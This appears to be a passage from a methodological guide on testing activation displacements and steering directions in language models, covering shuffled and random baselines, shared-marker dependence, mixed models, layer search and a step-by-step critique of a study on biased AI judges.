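Fournier and colleagues pointed out that differences can agree even when the partners don't belong together. Country names occupy one region of the embedding space and capitals another, so Paris minus China also points roughly from countries to capitals. To test whether the correct partner matters, they kept the first word of each pair, shuffled the second words, and compared the cosines between true differences with those between shuffled differences. Their pairing consistency score is the AUC for separating these two sets of cosines, averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means the true differences agree no better than the shuffled ones.

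They also made mismatched sets, for example by combining the singular nouns from one relation with the past-tense verbs from another. These are the average results for 40 relations in word2vec, a set of static embeddings:

| Type of relation | Average cosine: true partners | Shuffled partners | Mismatched sets | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, such as plurals | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.851 |
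| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.120 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge, such as capitals | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning, such as antonyms | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.539 |

For world knowledge, the mismatched sets agreed more closely than the true pairs. An average cosine of 0.2 is therefore poor evidence that the embeddings encode which capital belongs to which country. When Fournier and colleagues drew all the words at random, the average cosine was 0.000, so a random-word baseline would have been much too easy to beat.

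The equivalent for minimal pairs is to subtract the activations for another pair's clean input. This leaves the mean displacement unchanged, but each displacement now also contains the difference in content between two items. If the total variance rises from 100 to 1,000, as in the earlier comparison with unrelated texts, the average cosine falls from 4/104 to about 4/1,004. The true pairs have a higher average cosine mainly because the researcher wrote them to share content, which cancels in the subtraction. They would have the same advantage if the only consistent effect came from a difference in length.

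Shuffling can also make the true pairs seem to agree more than the shuffled ones when the feature has no effect. Suppose one shuffled displacement subtracts the clean version of the history item, and another starts from the biased version of that item. The history content then enters the two displacements with opposite signs and pushes their cosine below zero. The researcher should leave out comparisons between shuffled displacements that share an item.

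In a study of bias, this test therefore mostly checks the pairing. If the true pairs agree no better than the shuffled ones, either the two inputs in each pair have little content in common or the script has paired the wrong inputs.

### Unrelated edits

A stricter comparison uses other edits. Any fixed note added to a hundred different answers will probably produce displacements that agree to some extent, so the researcher needs to know how well harmless notes agree:

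1. Write several harmless notes as control edits.
2. Add each one to all the clean inputs and compute the displacements.
3. Compute the average cosine between pairs separately for each harmless note.
4. Compute the average cosine between the biasing note's displacements and each harmless note's displacements, always using different items for the two.

Step 3 measures how consistently an ordinary edit shifts the activations, and step 4 indicates how much of the biasing note's direction is shared with an ordinary edit. In the earlier example of a judge model, the favourable displacements are all (3, 1) and agree perfectly, but their cosine with the neutral displacement (3, 0) is 0.95, so most of that agreement comes from adding a note, whether favourable or neutral.

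Zhou and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 67 types of English grammatical error, with 1,000 pairs for each type. Displacements were clearly more similar within a type than between types. The gap between within-group and between-group similarity roughly halved with each step up to broader grammatical categories. Some types from different categories also had very similar displacements, including two that involve reflexive pronouns such as "himself". A researcher should therefore compare the biasing edit with several kinds of harmless edit, because a harmless edit that shares vocabulary with the biasing edit will give a much higher reference value than the others.

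### Why random vectors are too easy a comparison

Some studies compare their direction with random vectors instead. In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random one has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. For a model with 3,072 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.018, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than five standard deviations from zero.

But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If λ_k is the variance along the k-th principal direction, the cosine between two independent displacements with no shared effect has a standard deviation of about

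√(Σ λ_k²) / Σ λ_k

The standard deviation of the cosine equals 1/√d only if the variance is the same in every direction. If eight directions share half of the variance equally and the other 3,064 share the rest, the standard deviation is about 0.18, ten times 1/√d. A cosine of 0.1 between any two displacements is then unremarkable.

Luo and colleagues measured this crowding in Qwen3-14B. They used 128 pairs to build a steering vector intended to stop the model from agreeing with users who are wrong, and compared it with three kinds of reference vector. They scaled the vectors so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount.

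| Reference vectors | Standard deviation of cosine with the original | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 | Vectors with a larger steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in all dimensions | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 |
| Mean displacement after random sign changes | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 |

If the steering vector lay entirely within the top eight components, the standard deviation would be 1/√8, or 0.354. The observed value for those components is 0.338, which implies that about 90% of the vector's squared length lies in eight of the model's thousands of dimensions.

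The vectors with random signs are even closer to the original. Let u be the direction of the mean displacement. After random sign changes, the component along u and the length of the whole vector both shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so N cancels from their ratio. The standard deviation of the cosine is then approximately

A = √(average of (d_i · u)²) / √(average of ‖d_i‖²)

In this model, A was 0.606, and using more pairs would not necessarily have reduced it. All four vectors that steered more strongly than the original closely resembled it, with cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93.

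Randomly flipping the signs of the displacements therefore works well for testing the average cosine or the length of the mean, because both fall when displacements cancel. It works less well for testing whether a direction is special, because rescaling the shortened mean to a standard size can restore much of the original vector. This may have happened when Yuan and Vlachos shuffled their labels.

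Luo and colleagues also found that vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the original had 73% of its steering effect, so successful steering identifies a direction only loosely. They measured steering for only one behaviour, at one layer of one model.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a more favourable comparison over 109 combinations of settings. Steering vectors built from contrasting prompts shifted behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of equal length and vectors built from shuffled labels had average effects near zero. But an average near zero is expected if reversing a vector reverses its effect, even when many shuffled vectors lie close to the line of the original vector. The spread of the shuffled results is more informative, though 20 vectors per comparison give only a rough estimate of it. The paper notes that beating these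 controls does not establish that the direction is unique.

### Agreement within one wording and across wordings

Splitting the pairs at random tests whether the direction depends on which items the researcher chose. If every pair uses the same wording for the biasing edit, the split can't reveal whether the direction depends on that wording. Noël tested for both kinds of dependence, again while studying whether models represent being tested. He wrote six introductions that describe a test and six that describe ordinary use, and put them around identical task texts. Each of the 36 combinations of a test introduction and an ordinary-use introduction gave one mean difference in activations.

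Across ten models, two directions computed from the same wording and different halves of the items had a cosine of 0.9995. The direction from a single item had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from all the items. Directions from different wordings had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. These activations were averages over all the prompt's tokens, including those in the introductions, but using only the last token gave similar results (0.9835 for the same wording and 0.3520 for different wordings).

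Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in direction to something common to all wordings, 39.9% to the description of the test and 31.5% to the description of ordinary use. Each direction is compared with 35 others, ten of which share one of its two introductions. For the 25 that share neither, these percentages imply a cosine of only about 0.27. Some of the common part may reflect negation rather than being tested, because the three descriptions of ordinary use printed in full all deny that anyone is grading the model.

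The choice of wording also affected the conclusions. For four sizes of Qwen2.5, Noël measured how well each wording's direction separated test questions from real user requests, then correlated this score with model size. The correlation was positive for 21 wordings and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the sign, and both results fall within this range. Each correlation rests on only four models, but the differences between wordings were largely consistent across test items. When Noël split the items in half, the slopes for the 36 wordings correlated at 0.776 between the halves.

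Braun's results suggest that steering vectors depend on the prompt format in a similar way. He built vectors for the same behaviours with seven formats, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples and the answer itself. The cosines between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. When each side of every pair began with a fixed instruction and the answer was left out, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs for most behaviours. In the example with a true length of 2, ten pairs would give a cosine of only about 0.53. Braun's highly consistent vectors steered no better overall than his others. Much of their consistency probably came from repeating the same instruction in every pair.

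To keep shared wording from inflating the agreement, experimenters can write the biasing edit in several ways and report the average cosine between displacements that differ in both item and wording. If the edit adds a note about reviewers' opinions, the versions could include "87% of reviewers found this unhelpful", "Most readers disliked this answer" and "This response received poor ratings". Experimenters can also report the average cosine between displacements that share a wording but differ in item. If this second average is much higher, that suggests the direction mainly reflects the wording.

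### How much of a prompt's effect is a shared shift

The mean displacement fully describes an edit's effect only if the edit moves every activation by the same vector. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, tested how nearly this condition holds. They paired each text or picture with two questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and gave both versions to three language models and three models that also process images. They then looked for a rule that converts the activations for one question into those for the other, and tested it on held-out items.

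The simplest rule adds the mean displacement to every activation. The share of the change that it explains is

1 − (sum of ‖d_i − d̄‖²) / (sum of ‖d_i‖²)

If the displacements are equally long and there are many pairs, this nearly equals the average cosine between pairs. In the example with a true length of 2, it would be about 4%. The more flexible rules also allowed rotation and uniform scaling, then separate scaling of each axis, then any linear mixing of coordinates (an affine map), and finally a nonlinear function.

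The shared shift explained more of the change than any later step added, especially in early layers. But a shared shift leaves the distances between items unchanged, so it can't bring sad stories closer together or move them away from happy ones. Affine maps were the first step to reproduce nearly all of this regrouping, and the nonlinear function added little.

To test the effect on answers, Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with the converted one. Adding the shared shift often changed the answer, and the more flexible rules brought it closer to what the second question would have produced. In one set of examples, an image model received a picture with the question "What is the capital of France?", and the conversion was meant to make it count the people in the picture. The model answered "two" whatever the picture showed when the shared shift was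 used alone, but gave the right number for most pictures when rotation and scaling were added.

Changing the question is a much larger edit than adding a reviewers' note, so these results may overstate how complicated the effect of a small cue is. They may also overstate how much of the shift is shared across items, because every item had the same two questions and any effect of their wording counts as shared. In Llama-3-8B, rules found with paraphrases of the emotion question worked almost as well as the original ones, except in the earliest layers. In deeper layers, the shift estimated from emotional stories explained markedly less of the displacement when applied to texts in various writing styles. A study of bias can run the same test by estimating the mean displacement on one kind of text and calculating how much of the displacement it explains on another.

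### Detecting two opposed subgroups

A reviewers' note could make a judge harsher on weak answers and more lenient on strong ones. If this reverses a share p of the displacements, so that they equal −v while the rest equal v, the average cosine between pairs in a large set is (1 − 2p)². With 30% reversed, the average is 0.16, which could equally come from displacements that all lean weakly the same way. Comparing the means of two random halves won't distinguish these cases, because each half has about the same mixture and the means agree. In Vicidomini's study, the average displacements for affirmative and negated sentences had a cosine of −0.415. Even if the displacements within each kind of sentence had agreed perfectly, pooling equal numbers of both would have given an average cosine of 0.29, which might be mistaken for moderate agreement.

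The full distribution of cosines is more informative than the average. If the displacements form two opposed groups, there will be one cluster of positive cosines and another of negative ones, whereas if they all agree weakly, there will be a single cluster slightly above zero. When noise blurs the clusters, the researcher can compute the first uncentred principal component of the displacements and plot each displacement's position along it. Two groups on opposite sides of zero suggest that the edit has opposite effects on different inputs.

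However, splitting the displacements by the sign of their position always creates two groups with opposed means, even in pure noise. If the positions are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the group means are about +0.8 and −0.8. To avoid this, the researcher can use half of the pairs to find a property that predicts the sign, such as the quality of the answer or the presence of a negation, and then group the other half by that property. If the mean displacements of these two groups still have a negative cosine, the opposition is real and the researcher should report the groups separately.

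### Why confounds pass consistency tests

A confound that is the same in every pair gives the displacements a shared direction, as the difference in length did in the three-dimensional example. It raises the average cosine between pairs, the cosine between each displacement and the mean of the others, and the agreement between halves, and comparisons with random signs and shuffled partners don't rule it out. Unrelated edits reveal an effect of length only if they add as many tokens as the biasing feature does.

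A confound in the evaluation data can also make a direction look successful. The 400 items that Noël used to score directions were multiple-choice questions about being tested and real requests from users. A classifier that used only word counts separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.993. Noël then randomly reversed the differences in the published set of 204 contrasting questions, which removes any consistent link to being tested. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for the four models he checked, partly because the score uses the best layer and counts separation of either sign.

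The best protection is to run the consistency tests on h(biased) − h(control) instead of the usual displacement. Varying the wording of both the biasing note and the control exposes confounds specific to one phrase. But a difference shared by every version, such as a negation that appears only in the biasing notes, will still look like a consistent effect of the bias.

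## Sample size, dependence between pairs and the choice of layer

The tests of agreement treat every pair as a separate piece of evidence. But pairs that share a marker, a template or a question are not independent, because anything unusual about the shared part affects all of them. If "lady" is more old-fashioned than "gentleman", every pair that uses these two words includes that difference, and adding more pairs with the same words won't average it out.

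### Hundreds of pairs from eight markers

Hai and Li's 340 gender pairs come from 340 contexts but only eight marker pairs, so each marker pair has to serve about 42 contexts. The displacement for context i with marker pair j is then

d_i = μ + m_j + e_i

where μ is the true mean displacement, m_j is the deviation that all pairs with the same markers share, and e_i is the deviation specific to the item. If the marker pairs occur equally often, then

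variance of the mean = (marker variance)/8 + (item variance)/340

These are the results for a total variance of 100, as in the earlier examples:

| Marker variance | Item variance | Marker term | Item term | Variance of the mean | Equivalent number of independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 340 |
| 2 | 98 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 186 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.25 | 0.26 | 1.51 | 66 |
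| 30 | 70 | 3.75 | 0.21 | 3.96 | 25 |

The marker term is the larger of the two when markers account for more than 2.3% of the total variance. If the marker variance is 10, using ten times as many contexts would reduce the variance of the mean by only 16%, while doubling the marker pairs from eight to 16 would reduce it by 41%.

Shared markers also introduce an error into the correction for the noise floor. Two random halves of the pairs both contain all eight marker pairs, so the inner product of their means has an expected value of ‖μ‖² + (marker variance)/8. For a true length of 2 and a marker variance of 10, that is 5.25 instead of 4. Splitting the marker pairs between the halves, four in each, removes this error.

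The contexts overlap too. In Hai and Li's data, the professions share five sentence frames, the traits share three, and the activities share three. If the three groups use different frames, there are only 11 frames, and the variance has an additional term for frames and another for professions, traits and activities.

### Treating markers and templates as samples

Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) trace psychologists' debate about this problem to Coleman in 1964 and Clark in 1973. Clark showed how to test whether a result from a sample of words holds for the population of words it came from. Treating the sample as if it were the whole population is the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". The usual tests at the time averaged over either the words or the participants. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such tests and found that, in extreme cases,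 false positives were at least ten times as common as they should have been.

The modern remedy, which *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) recommends for psychology experiments, is a mixed model with crossed random effects. "Random" means that the markers are a sample from a larger set, and "crossed" means that the same markers appear with many templates and the same templates with many markers. For displacements, each row of data is one pair, and y is the displacement's projection onto a direction estimated from other pairs. In the R package lme4, the model is

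y ~ 1 + (1 | marker) + (1 | frame) + (1 | content)

The "1" at the start is the average effect, and each term in brackets lets one source of variation shift all the pairs that share it. Eight marker pairs give only a rough estimate of the marker variance: if the marker effects are normally distributed and the items add little noise, the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 4 times the estimate.

A brain imaging study shows how much this can matter. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalysed scans of 111 people who had all seen the same 20 faces and three geometric shapes. In the standard analysis, the amygdala responded more to faces than to shapes with a z-score of 26, and more to angry than to fearful faces with a z-score of 3.3. When the analysis allowed for variation between pictures, the z-scores fell to 2.8 and 0.7. In their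 simulations, ignoring this variation produced false positives in up to 65% of experiments when the nominal rate was 5%.

The problem nearly disappeared when participants saw different material. In one task, a program chose arithmetic problems for each person from a set of over 7,000, and the correction reduced the average z-score by only 4%. Nearly everyone in that task also heard the same six stories, and for those the reduction was 45%. A study of names can likewise give each context its own pair of names instead of reusing eight. This isn't possible with "he" and "she", but a study that asks only about those two words doesn't need to generalise to others.

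Reusing markers also limits statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that when the number of stimuli is fixed, adding participants raises power only up to a ceiling, which can be well below 100%. In a bias study, contexts correspond to participants and markers to stimuli. If the effect varies between marker pairs with a standard deviation as large as the average effect, a two-sided test at the 5% level with eight marker pairs has at most a 68% chance of detecting the effect, however many contexts there are. With 16 pairs, the ceiling is 96%. When participants and stimuli contribute about equally to the variation, Judd and colleagues advise enlarging whichever sample is smaller.

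Noël found a similar imbalance between items and wordings in his study of whether models represent being tested. He estimated how reliably his score ranked four sizes of Qwen2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one wording and one sample of items, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. The estimate for the full design was 0.629 when its 36 wordings were treated as unrelated, but 0.257 when the analysis allowed for the introductions they share. These figures are rough because they come from only four models, but the contrast between items and wordings is large.

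### Resampling and holding out whole groups

A mixed model needs one number per pair, so it can't directly give the uncertainty of a measure such as the average cosine or the length of the mean. For these, the researcher can resample whole groups:

1. Draw eight marker pairs at random from the eight, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the displacements for each marker pair drawn, twice if it came up twice.
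3. Recompute the measure.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

For the average cosine, the researcher should compare only displacements with different markers. Otherwise, a marker pair drawn twice adds comparisons between a displacement and its own copy, which have a cosine of 1. Even when groups are resampled correctly, eight groups give a standard error about 6% too small, and the interval should use the wider t distribution with seven degrees of freedom. Bao and Srikumar, whose 6,684 pairs of stories came from 115 templates, computed standard errors by template and used a t distribution for the types of story with few templates.

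The random-sign test needs the same change. All displacements with the same marker pair should change sign together, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns for eight marker pairs. Reversing every sign doesn't change the average cosine, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or about 0.008.

When a researcher tests a direction on new data, the split between training and test data should also follow the groups. Hai and Li kept each context entirely in either the training or the test data, but they describe no such rule for markers. A classifier tested on a new context would therefore almost certainly have been trained on the same marker words, and it could score perfectly by recognising 16 words or phrases. Each context combined a frame with its content, so the profession in a test sentence, such as doctor, could also appear in training sentences.

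A stricter test divides both the marker pairs and the templates into two sets. The researcher estimates the direction from the first set of markers in the first set of templates, and tests it on the second set of markers in the second set of templates. This leaves the other two combinations, half the data, unused, but swapping the sets' roles gives more estimates.

In one test, Hai and Li applied classifiers trained on gendered sentences to 160 sentences in which a neutral word such as "person" replaced the gender marker. These sentences named 16 professions, nine male-dominated and seven female-dominated. The AUC for telling the two kinds of profession apart ranged from 0.688 to 0.873 across six models, which suggests that the direction captures more than the marker words.

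However, the evidence is weaker than their p-values imply. If a classifier has no information, its AUC on independent test data has a standard deviation of

σ₀ = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₂)]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers in the two classes. For 90 and 70 sentences, σ₀ is 0.046, which gives the p-value of 0.000024 that they report for the weakest result. But the label depends only on the profession, so there are really nine cases against seven, and σ₀ is 0.150. If the AUCs stayed the same when computed over professions, the weakest would have a p-value of about 0.11 and the strongest about 0.006.

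They also trained classifiers directly on the neutral sentences, reached an AUC of 1.000, and concluded that the models fully encode occupational stereotypes. If they split the data by context here as well, a classifier could get this score by memorising the 16 professions.

### Adjusting for length and frequency by regression

When the members of a pair differ in length or word frequency, and the difference varies between pairs, regression can estimate what would remain without it:

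y_i = a + b₁·(length difference) + b₂·(log frequency difference) + marker and template effects + error

Here y_i is again the displacement's projection onto a direction estimated from other pairs, and each difference is the biased input's value minus the clean input's. If the differences are not centred, the intercept a is the expected projection for a pair whose members have the same length and frequency. Many analysts centre them by subtracting their averages, which makes the intercept equal to the unadjusted mean.

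The six unbalanced name pairs in the earlier example had displacements of (2, gap), with frequency gaps of −3, −2, −2, −1, −1 and 0. Their projections onto the direction of their mean, (0.8, −0.6), are 3.4, 2.8, 2.8, 2.2, 2.2 and 1.6, with an average of 2.5. The regression gives

y = 1.6 − 0.6·gap

so the frequency gap accounts for 0.9 of the average of 2.5. The intercept is 1.6, not the group's true effect of 2, because the direction itself leans toward frequency. Running the regression separately for each coordinate of the displacement avoids this problem and gives an intercept of (2, 0), the true effect.

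The method fails when every pair has the same length difference. If a reviewers' note always adds 12 tokens, the regression can estimate only the sum a + 12·b₁. An average projection of 2.5 could mean that the verdict contributes 2.5 and length nothing, or that the verdict contributes 0.1 and each token 0.2. Most software will drop one of the terms or report an error. If it drops the length term without warning, the intercept looks adjusted for length but still includes length's contribution.

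A little variation is barely better, because the intercept describes a pair with no length difference, far from any pair in the data. Compared with the variance of a simple mean, the variance of the intercept is larger by a factor of

1 + (average difference)² / (variance of the differences)

If the notes add 11, 12 or 13 tokens equally often, this factor is 217. If they add anything from 0 to 24 tokens, it is 3.8. Neutral control notes of various lengths are a better source of variation in length than small changes to the biasing note. Their rows need a separate indicator to distinguish them from those with the biasing note.

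Shared markers limit the regression as well. With eight marker pairs, the frequency difference takes at most eight values, even across 340 contexts. If the length difference also depends only on the markers, the regression estimates an intercept and two slopes from effectively eight data points. The regression also assumes linear effects, although the effect of added tokens on attention levels off as a note gets longer.

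Adjustment can reduce precision even when it barely changes the estimate. When Bao and Srikumar adjusted for 15 properties of the stories, how often language models chose one story over the other changed by at most 0.06. For human participants, one effect went from 0.61 to 0.60, where 0.5 means no preference, but its interval widened enough that it was no longer statistically significant.

### Searching over layers and positions

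A model with 32 layers and five candidate reading positions has 160 places to measure a displacement. If there is no effect anywhere and the tests are independent, searching all 32 layers at just one position has an 81% chance of finding at least one result with p < 0.05. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance is lower, but the largest of many noisy results is still, on average, larger than the true effect.

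Hai and Li simulated studies of 24 tests, one for each combination of six models and four social attributes, using random noise in place of activations. At least one test gave a false positive in 83% to 95% of these studies. This is more than the 71% expected from 24 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, because each test was too lenient. When they widened σ₀ by a factor of 1.4 and divided the threshold by 24, the rate fell to 3% or less in their larger simulations.

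They also compared all the layers of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On minimal pairs, the AUC was about 1 at every layer, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. On data in which only 30% of the sentences had a marker, the best layer scored 0.9 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the last layer, and the best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases. They don't mention using separate data to choose the layer, so part of this gain may come from picking the highest of a dozen noisy scores.

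The simplest solution is to choose the layer and position using one set of pairs, then measure the effect on a second set that has different markers and templates. Choosing the layer and position in advance also works. Hai and Li used the middle layer for most of their experiments.

If there are too few pairs to divide, the researcher can include the search in the random-sign test:

1. Compute the statistic at every layer and position and keep the largest value.
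2. Reverse the signs of randomly chosen groups of displacements, using the same signs at every layer and position.
3. Recompute every statistic and again keep only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and compare the original maximum with the maxima from the repeats.

Using the same signs everywhere preserves the similarity between layers, so this test is less strict than dividing the threshold by 160. The statistic has to be comparable across layers. Activation vectors often get longer in later layers, so those layers would dominate if the statistic were the length of the mean displacement. The average cosine is less affected by this growth.

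The number of permutations also limits how small the p-value can be. With 50 permutations, it can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. Dividing 0.05 by 32 layers gives a threshold of 0.0016, which requires at least 639 permutations. With eight marker pairs, the number of distinct sign patterns sets a limit of 0.008, which more permutations can't lower.

Implementation details add further options. Noël tried 12 ways of implementing the same published method, varying details such as which layers counted toward the maximum and which tokens he left out before averaging. In that analysis, the implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the score, more than any other single source. Researchers should therefore settle these details before the search or count them as part of it.

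### Why perfect scores on pairs say little about ordinary text

Hai and Li's theory explains why their near-perfect AUCs on template pairs are uninformative. They measure the separation s between two groups as the distance between the groups' mean activations relative to the spread within each group:

s² = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two means and Σ is the covariance matrix within each group. They then suppose that only a fraction α of the texts contain a marker, and that the activations of the other texts are centred halfway between the groups and reveal nothing about the label. The best AUC that any classifier can reach is

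AUC = α²·Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The three terms correspond to what can happen when someone draws one text from each class. Both texts have a marker with probability α², and their scores are then a full separation apart. Only one has a marker with probability 2α(1 − α), which halves the distance. Otherwise neither has one, and the classifier can only guess.

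For s = 8 and α = 0.3, the formula gives

0.09 × 1.000 + 0.42 × 0.998 + 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.754

The same model would score almost exactly 1 on pairs, where every text has a marker.

| Separation | AUC, all texts marked | AUC, 30% marked | AUC, 5% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.647 | 0.526 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.722 | 0.541 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.754 | 0.549 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.755 | 0.549 |

On pairs, any separation above about 4 gives a score that looks perfect. The separation was 39.8 for age in GPT-2 XL and 8.3 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but both scored 1.000. When only 30% of the texts have a marker, the result depends almost entirely on that percentage. The measured AUCs then ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, a little below the theoretical maximum, as expected for classifiers trained on 300 sentences. Nonlinear classifiers usually did worse.

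In paraphrased sentences, the separation for gender in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.3 to 2.8. The AUC on pairs fell only to 0.984, but according to the formula, the best possible AUC with 30% of texts marked would fall from 0.754 to about 0.69.

The formula does not fully carry over to real text, because Hai and Li gave the unmarked sentences random labels, which no classifier could predict. In ordinary text, a sentence without a pronoun can still hint at gender, for example by mentioning a profession. When Hai and Li made the labels of unmarked sentences agree with occupational stereotypes 75% of the time, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 as markers became rare, instead of falling toward 0.5.

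### When a null result means too little data

In Hai and Li's opening example, a classifier scores 0.55 on 100 sentences that contain few markers, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. According to the formula, 0.55 is the best possible score for a model with a separation of 8 if 5% of the sentences have a marker. With 50 sentences in each class, σ₀ is 0.058, so even an ideal classifier would have only about a 21% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

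For 80% power, the expected AUC has to exceed 0.5 by (1.645 + 0.842)·σ₀. With equal classes, this requires about

n = 6.18 / [3·(AUC − 0.5)²]

test texts. With a separation of 8, that is 32 texts if 30% have a marker but about 875 if only 5% do. Trained classifiers need more than this. In simulations with a known separation, they needed 2 to 2.5 times as large a share of marked texts as the theory requires. Hai and Li's allowance for cross-validation, in which a classifier is repeatedly trained on part of the data and tested on the rest, also nearly doubles the number of texts. Repeating cross-validation with new random splits doesn't provide new data. When they treated five such repeats as independent, 22% to 37% of tests on pure noise were significant.

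Hai and Li also give a shortcut for the smallest detectable share of marked texts:

α* ≈ 2.05·(1.645 + 0.842) / (s√n)

The approximation is accurate only for small separations. For a separation of 8 and 100 texts, it gives 6%, while the full formula gives 16%. All the separations measured on templates were above 8, so the full formula is better for planning a study of this kind.

A null result is more useful when reported with an upper limit. If a classifier scores 0.52 on 100 texts, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.62. With a separation of 8, an ideal classifier would score 0.62 if about 12% of the texts had a gender marker, so the result can't rule out that the model represents gender clearly wherever the text mentions it.

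## A study of biased AI judges, checked step by step

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu and colleagues, July 2026) gives enough detail for a reader to apply most of these checks to it. Xu and colleagues conclude that biased inputs shift a judge's activations along a few directions specific to each type of bias. The main question for each result is whether a harmless note would have produced it too.

### How Xu and colleagues built the data

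Xu and colleagues took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, on subjects including school mathematics, medicine and social stereotypes. For each of the 4,500 questions, they picked one of six language models at random to write an answer. They then made a favourable and an unfavourable version of every answer for each of seven biasing features, which gave 63,000 edited answers.

The last two columns give the average change in the score from Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the clean answers 5.84 out of 10 on average.

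| Feature | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Change, favourable | Change, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' verdict | 96% rated the answer high-quality | 19% did | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Person providing the answer | An LGBTQ+ advocate | A known extremist | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Citations | A reference | "Citation needed" marks and a warning | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Wordiness | Longer prose | Shorter prose | +0.16 | −0.60 |
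| Revision | Carefully revised | Raw AI output that nobody reviewed | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Supposed author | "GPT-4:" | "GPT-2:" | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Detached and technical | Exasperated | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Seven models acted as judges. Unfavourable edits lowered the average score given by every judge, by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable edits raised it by 0.02 to 0.24 points, but these averages exclude edits to the reviewers' verdict and to the person providing the answer. Favourable versions of those two edits lowered scores. Including them reduces the average gain for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.24 to 0.07 points, although the two figures come from slightly different sets of questions.

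For the internal measurements, Xu and colleagues used three open models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the activation at the prompt's last token in every layer, and ran each input separately to avoid interference from padding. Every prompt ends with the same instruction to output a single number, so the last tokens match, but their positions usually differ because most of the edits change the length of the answer.

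The prompts printed in the paper have a slot for the answer but none for the question. If the judge was given only the answer, it often had little information about whether "(B)" was correct, so a reviewers' verdict would be useful evidence. The score changes might be smaller if the judge were also given the question.

### What the human ratings establish

To check whether the edits made the answers worse, Xu and colleagues had graduate students in computer science compare edited answers with the originals, on a scale where 3 meant equivalent and 5 much better. Three students rated each pair, and there were 250 pairs for each of the six features other than the supposed author. The average ratings for accuracy, logic, completeness and overall quality all lay between 2.94 and 3.04, and all passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30.

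This is good evidence that a language model did little damage when it rewrote the prose to change wordiness and tone. Xu and colleagues go further for the notes and citation marks, arguing that the judge's lower scores must be an overreaction because people did not mark these answers down.

The comparison between the raters and the judge isn't fair, because the raters saw both versions of an answer and could tell that the text was the same apart from the added material, while the judge saw one version at a time. In a fair comparison, one group of raters would grade the answers with the notes and another group would grade them without, both using the judge's scale. The paper also doesn't state whether the raters saw favourable or unfavourable edits. If they saw both, ratings above and below 3 could cancel out in the average.

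### Splitting the score changes

The clean answers have no note, but the two polarities allow a rough separation of the effect of having a note from the effect of its content. If any note of a given kind changes the score by n, and its content then adds c or subtracts c, then

favourable change = n + c

unfavourable change = n − c

The average of the two changes is n, and half their difference is c. For the reviewers' verdict, n = (−0.46 − 1.56)/2 = −1.01 and c = (−0.46 + 1.56)/2 = 0.55.

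| Added text | Shared part, n | Content either way, c |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' verdict | −1.01 | 0.55 |
| Person providing the answer | −0.57 | 0.38 |
| Supposed author | −0.19 | 0.20 |
| Revision | +0.10 | 0.67 |

By this calculation, most of the 1.56-point drop comes from mentioning reviewers at all, whatever their verdict. Nearly all of the revision notes' effect, by contrast, comes from their content.

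The split assumes that good and bad news have equal and opposite effects. Xu and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as a sign that judges lower scores for unfavourable cues more readily than they raise them for favourable ones. Such an asymmetry would also make n negative. But it can't easily explain why the favourable reviewers' note lowered the average score on all nine benchmarks, by between 0.18 and 0.78 points. With that asymmetry, the note should have raised the score a little or left it unchanged.

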